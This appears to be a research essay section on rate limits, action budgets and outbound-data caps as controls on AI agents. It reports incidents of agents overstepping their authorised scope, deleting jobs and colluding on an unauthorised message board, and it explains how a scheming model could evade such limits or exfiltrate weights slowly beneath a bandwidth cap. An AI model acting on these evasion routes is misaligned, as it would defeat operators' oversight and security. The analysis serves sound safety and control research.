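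A rate limit usually falls into the last group, because the agent can continue after a refusal. One of the gates that Zhao and colleagues tested also let the agent continue. From 7,200 recorded runs without a gate, they could conclude only that the harm rate with this gate would be between 10.0% and 45.1%. They then took the 2,929 runs in which the gate would have blocked something, restored each to its saved state just before the block, and let the agent continue. This gave an estimate of 15.8%, close to the 16.5% they measured in live runs. The result met the standard they had set in advance of at most 25% harm and at least 37% task success, after allowing for sampling error. For this gate and a second one together, the restored runs used about half as many model calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions reliably.

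The method depends on what Zhao and colleagues call "no anticipation", which means that nothing the operator leaves unchanged, including the agent, responds to news of the new rule. If the operator announces the gate, the agent may behave differently before the gate has blocked anything, in which case the recorded actions no longer show what it would do. Under the known-rules assumption, a scheming model knows about the change whether or not anyone announces it. Restoring a saved state doesn't solve this problem, because the agent reached that state under the old rule. The evaluator has to rerun the agent from the beginning, with the new limit in force and disclosed.

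In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of telling agents about a gate that ended a run at the first risky action. They ran 400 tasks twice, once without mentioning the gate and once with an announcement in the prompt. The gate ended 153 of the unannounced runs and 181 of the announced ones, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 12.0). Predictions based on records from agents that didn't know about the gate were correct for the unannounced runs but too low for the announced ones.

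Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 runs in both cases. That is too few to rule out a sizeable change, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The experiment also did not test a neutral sentence, so the extra stops may come from adding text rather than from what the text said about the gate. Whichever explanation is right, the records did not predict what happened once the prompt changed.

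The agents in all these tests were honest models of moderate size that made no attempt to evade oversight, so even the live results measure how ordinary agents respond to a gate. To learn how a scheming model would respond, the operator would also need runs in which something plays an adversary that knows its limits. Those runs go out of date when the operator changes the cap, because the adversary would plan around the new one.

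## Limits in deployed systems and the record of incidents

Companies have to set limits before anyone has tested them against an adversary that knows what they are. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was restricting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the company's monitoring or safeguards.

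### A limit on outbound data

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the restriction among more than 100 new security measures. Many of the others follow established practice, but Anthropic considered this one more experimental and called the limits "preliminary" in its announcement.

The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so the limits force a thief to keep sending data for a long time. If the unusual traffic sets off an alarm, security systems can block the rest of the transfer. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into many of the company's other systems.

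Copying one terabyte takes 11.6 days at one megabyte a second and 1.2 days at ten megabytes a second. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", so the table also shows a three-terabyte model. The rates are illustrative because Anthropic's descriptions of the limits give no figures.

| Outbound limit | One terabyte | Three terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 34.7 days |
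| 10 megabytes a second | 1.2 days | 3.5 days |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 8.3 hours |

A security team can also set the limit based on its own response time. If it needs 14 days to notice and stop a theft of three terabytes, it has to keep the limit below about 2.5 megabytes a second. Bursts matter less for data transfers than for actions, since even an initial burst of ten gigabytes is only 1% of a terabyte.

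### Customers' traffic

A company that sells a model's answers has to set its limit on outgoing data high enough to deliver them. A service that sends its customers a terabyte of text a day averages 11.6 megabytes a second, and its limit has to be higher to allow for busy hours. A thief who took over the whole channel could therefore copy a one-terabyte model in less than a day.

A thief who used the whole limit would probably be noticed, because every customer's request would fail. To avoid disrupting the service, the thief can use only the gap between normal traffic and the limit. If traffic averages one terabyte a day and the limit is 25% higher, the gap is a quarter of a terabyte a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model takes four days and a three-terabyte model takes 12. Traffic would then stay at the limit day and night, which a simple alarm can detect. A thief who used only a tenth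 of the gap would be harder to notice but would need 40 or 120 days.

The limit therefore prevents a theft within hours, but the operator still needs an alarm for one that takes weeks. A theft that takes years may be of little use to a competitor, because newer models will have overtaken the stolen one, but an old copy might still serve a scheming model that is trying to preserve itself.

The limit also doesn't prevent misuse of a model that stays where it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that came to light in April 2026, in which a few contractors gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, that access included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors didn't need them to use the model. A scheming model with access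 to a company's internal systems could also do harm there without copying itself.

### What Anthropic wrote in 2026

The February 2026 risk report lists the outbound limits first among ten notable security controls. According to Anthropic, they make large-scale theft of the weights "more time-consuming and detectable". Anthropic no longer calls the limits preliminary in this entry. In 2025, it hoped they would become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, but it doesn't claim here that they have.

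Anthropic used the same wording later in 2026 in its risk report on Mythos Preview. It acknowledged that its blocking measures, which include the outbound limits, were "not directly targeted" at the ways the model itself might cause serious harm. But it expected them to make some of these harder to carry out, especially for a model trying to avoid detection.

Both risk reports exclude nation-state attackers and "sophisticated insiders" from what the security programme is meant to withstand. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An agent working inside the company may resemble such an insider more than an outside hacker, and Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview occasionally receives relatively sensitive internal access. A bandwidth limit also applies to an insider's traffic, provided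 the insider can't change the limit. But because Anthropic excludes these insiders, its general assurances about weight security don't establish how well the limit would hold against a scheming model.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic requires limits on outbound data in other companies' data centres. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic has committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their own cloud services. In 2025, Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent security controls and gave nine examples. The examples did not include limits on outbound data, though the list may have been incomplete.

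*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next risk report, says the outbound limits were still on the list of ten controls in August. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the outbound limits have a known weakness. Withholding such details may be sensible, but it means outsiders must rely on the company's own judgement of how well the limits work.

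In 2025, Anthropic described the limits as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, it doubted that such isolation would be feasible within one to two years. The October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more optimistic. The company had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include matching physical security. A model that serves customers must also send out its answers, so the operator would still have to decide how much data may leave.

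### Budgets for agents that make mistakes

Limits on an agent's actions can also guard against ordinary mistakes. Malhotra, whose team at Anthropic maintains the systems that test and merge code, proposes budgets as an alternative to permissions that are either on or off. An agent that isn't allowed to delete anything soon needs a person to approve routine cleanup, while one with unrestricted permission can delete everything because of a single mistake.

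His budgets depend on how much the agent can do, how quickly, whether it can undo its actions, and who will notice them. An agent might have a larger hourly allowance for deleting its own jobs than for changing an area it shares with others. The allowance refills automatically, so the agent doesn't have to keep requesting more access for routine work.

Malhotra also separates actions whose mistakes are obvious from actions whose mistakes are hard to see. His team lets its agent turn software tests back on but requires a person to turn them off. If the agent wrongly turns a test on, the test fails visibly and an engineer can turn it off again, but if it wrongly turns one off, a bug reaches users unnoticed. The rule also helps against a scheming model because it applies whatever the agent intends, though it depends on engineers recognising which actions can do hidden damage.

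For actions that use few resources, the team relies on monitoring totals, which Malhotra compares to a smoke detector. After monitoring flagged the agent that opened too many investigations, the engineers instructed it to look for a common cause first. When the same pattern recurred, the agent grouped the failures and opened fewer investigations. The instruction fixed a mistake by an agent that was trying to help, but a scheming model might follow it equally well and keep its hidden goal.

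Two other accounts from Anthropic show why counting actions can help when monitoring fails. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic's automated monitor flagged both incidents, but the next stage of review did not pass them on to staff, probably because it concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an agent outside the monitoring system deleted many jobs, and staff learned of it from the damage.

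An hourly cap on deletions could have reduced the losses without anyone reading a transcript, but it wouldn't have shown why the agent deleted the jobs. In the August case, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Twenty-two incidents

Bouke's audit of 102 evaluations also covered 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In each, an agent caused or tried to cause an effect that its operator had not authorised. Bouke included only incidents with a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a regulator.

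| What the sources indicate | Incidents out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The agent could not complete its task within its authorised scope | 6 |
| Unclear whether it could | 9 |
| The agent continued rather than stopping or asking for help | 13 |
| No information about stopping | 5 |
| Several agents took part | 7 |
| The environment let the out-of-scope effect happen | 20 |

Only one of the incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened in ordinary deployment. Twelve happened during evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Developers watch their own tests closely but may never see what happens on a customer's systems, so the low count in deployment doesn't mean that deployed agents are safer.

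The environment prevented the effect in only two incidents, both of them experiments designed to keep it inside the test system. The proportion of incidents in which the effect occurred is high partly because an agent that tries something forbidden and fails is less likely to prompt a public report. The audit therefore can't show how often boundaries hold. The reports also omit how many attempts failed before the successful one and how many a boundary blocked.

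In 19 of the 22 cases, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had open outbound network access. The operators had in effect intended a limit of zero outbound requests, but nothing enforced it. A rate limit might have reduced the number of unauthorised effects, but it would not have prevented harm that needed only one request.

Slow detection also weakens what a limit can guarantee. In one case, OpenAI took 54 days, from 18 June to 11 August, to detect an event involving an Australian government statistics portal. In that time, an agent allowed a burst of 60 actions and 20 more an hour could take 25,980 actions. At one megabyte a second, it could send 4.7 terabytes out of a network. Many of the other reports don't give a detection date, which rules out the same calculation.

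The 13 agents that continued may have had different reasons, and some agents stopped. Google's Gemini broke off all three of its intrusions once it identified the targets as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfiguration stopped the command from working, and the model tried seven more times. A low action budget would have ended that run sooner because it doesn't depend on the agent's own stop command.

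In 86% of the incidents, a second reader agreed with Bouke's first reading about whether several agents took part, and in 77% they agreed about stopping. They agreed in only 55% about whether the task could be completed within scope, mostly because one reader inferred an answer where the other marked it unknown. The count of six is therefore less certain than the other counts, and could rise considerably if the nine unclear reports gave more information.

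The largest incident, an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, became public in July 2026. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly separate OpenAI agents took part, so the limits on a single agent did not reflect what the group could do. A shared budget would have limited the group only if every action had passed through the software that kept the count.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026 after incidents in its own evaluations, describes a response that went beyond limits on actions. The company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, added automated checks, and extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Some environments had not yet been manually reviewed when most training had resumed.

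### Why unsolved tasks stand out

Bouke uses a figure from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident to compare solved and unsolved tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, 93% were among those 198.

If the agents discussed 100 tasks, 93 were among the 198 unsolved tasks and seven were among the 700 solved ones. That would be 47% of the unsolved tasks and 1% of the solved ones, a ratio of about 47. The ratio does not depend on how many tasks they discussed, but because the published 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

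An agent was not necessarily 47 times as likely to break a rule at each attempt, because the report does not give the number of attempts on each task. If the agents made ten times as many attempts on an unsolved task, the difference per attempt would be only about fivefold. A task that no model has solved may also be possible but very hard. The figure measures which tasks the agents discussed, not how often they went on to cause harm.

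Even so, the ratio suggests that limits could be more effective if operators adjusted them to the agent's task. Letting an agent keep trying a task it can't complete costs money and may give it more opportunities to overstep. A smaller budget for such tasks, along with a working way for the agent to give up, would remove some of those opportunities with little loss of useful work. But a scheming model might respond by acting sooner, as in the example of the agent that oversteps on its last permitted attempt.

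OpenAI also reported how participation in the message board varied with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting. Bouke's reading of a chart puts participation close to zero at the three lowest of seven settings and at about 7% at the highest. This result does not by itself justify a tighter compute cap, because the settings are ordered levels rather than measured amounts of compute, and a model that thinks less may be less able to do the legitimate work.

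In the most complete release in Bouke's audit of evaluations, none of the 840 runs contained unauthorised tool calls, at either low or maximum effort. Agents did probe the rules more often at maximum effort. The two results are compatible because the tasks in those runs were feasible and the software blocked the forbidden tools.

### Looking for a known schemer

Neither the 22 incidents nor the accidents at Anthropic isolate the effect of a limit on a model known to be scheming. Bouke's search wasn't exhaustive, so such a case could exist elsewhere. The audit also didn't record which action budgets or compute caps applied in each incident, or whether the agents knew about them.

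Many of the agents seem to have been pursuing the tasks they had been given. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions to get past technical obstacles, usually openly. Its monitoring found the model being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. Anthropic had no evidence that this behaviour was connected to a hidden goal, but a model that hid its goal successfully might leave no such evidence.

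Incident counts are an unreliable measure of whether limits work, because a limit that stops a harmful plan early may leave nothing to report, and a scheming model that carries out its plan slowly within the limit may go unnoticed. To isolate the effect of a limit, researchers would need a model whose hidden goal they had established independently. They would then have to change only the limit, tell the model about each change, and compare the harm the model caused under each limit.
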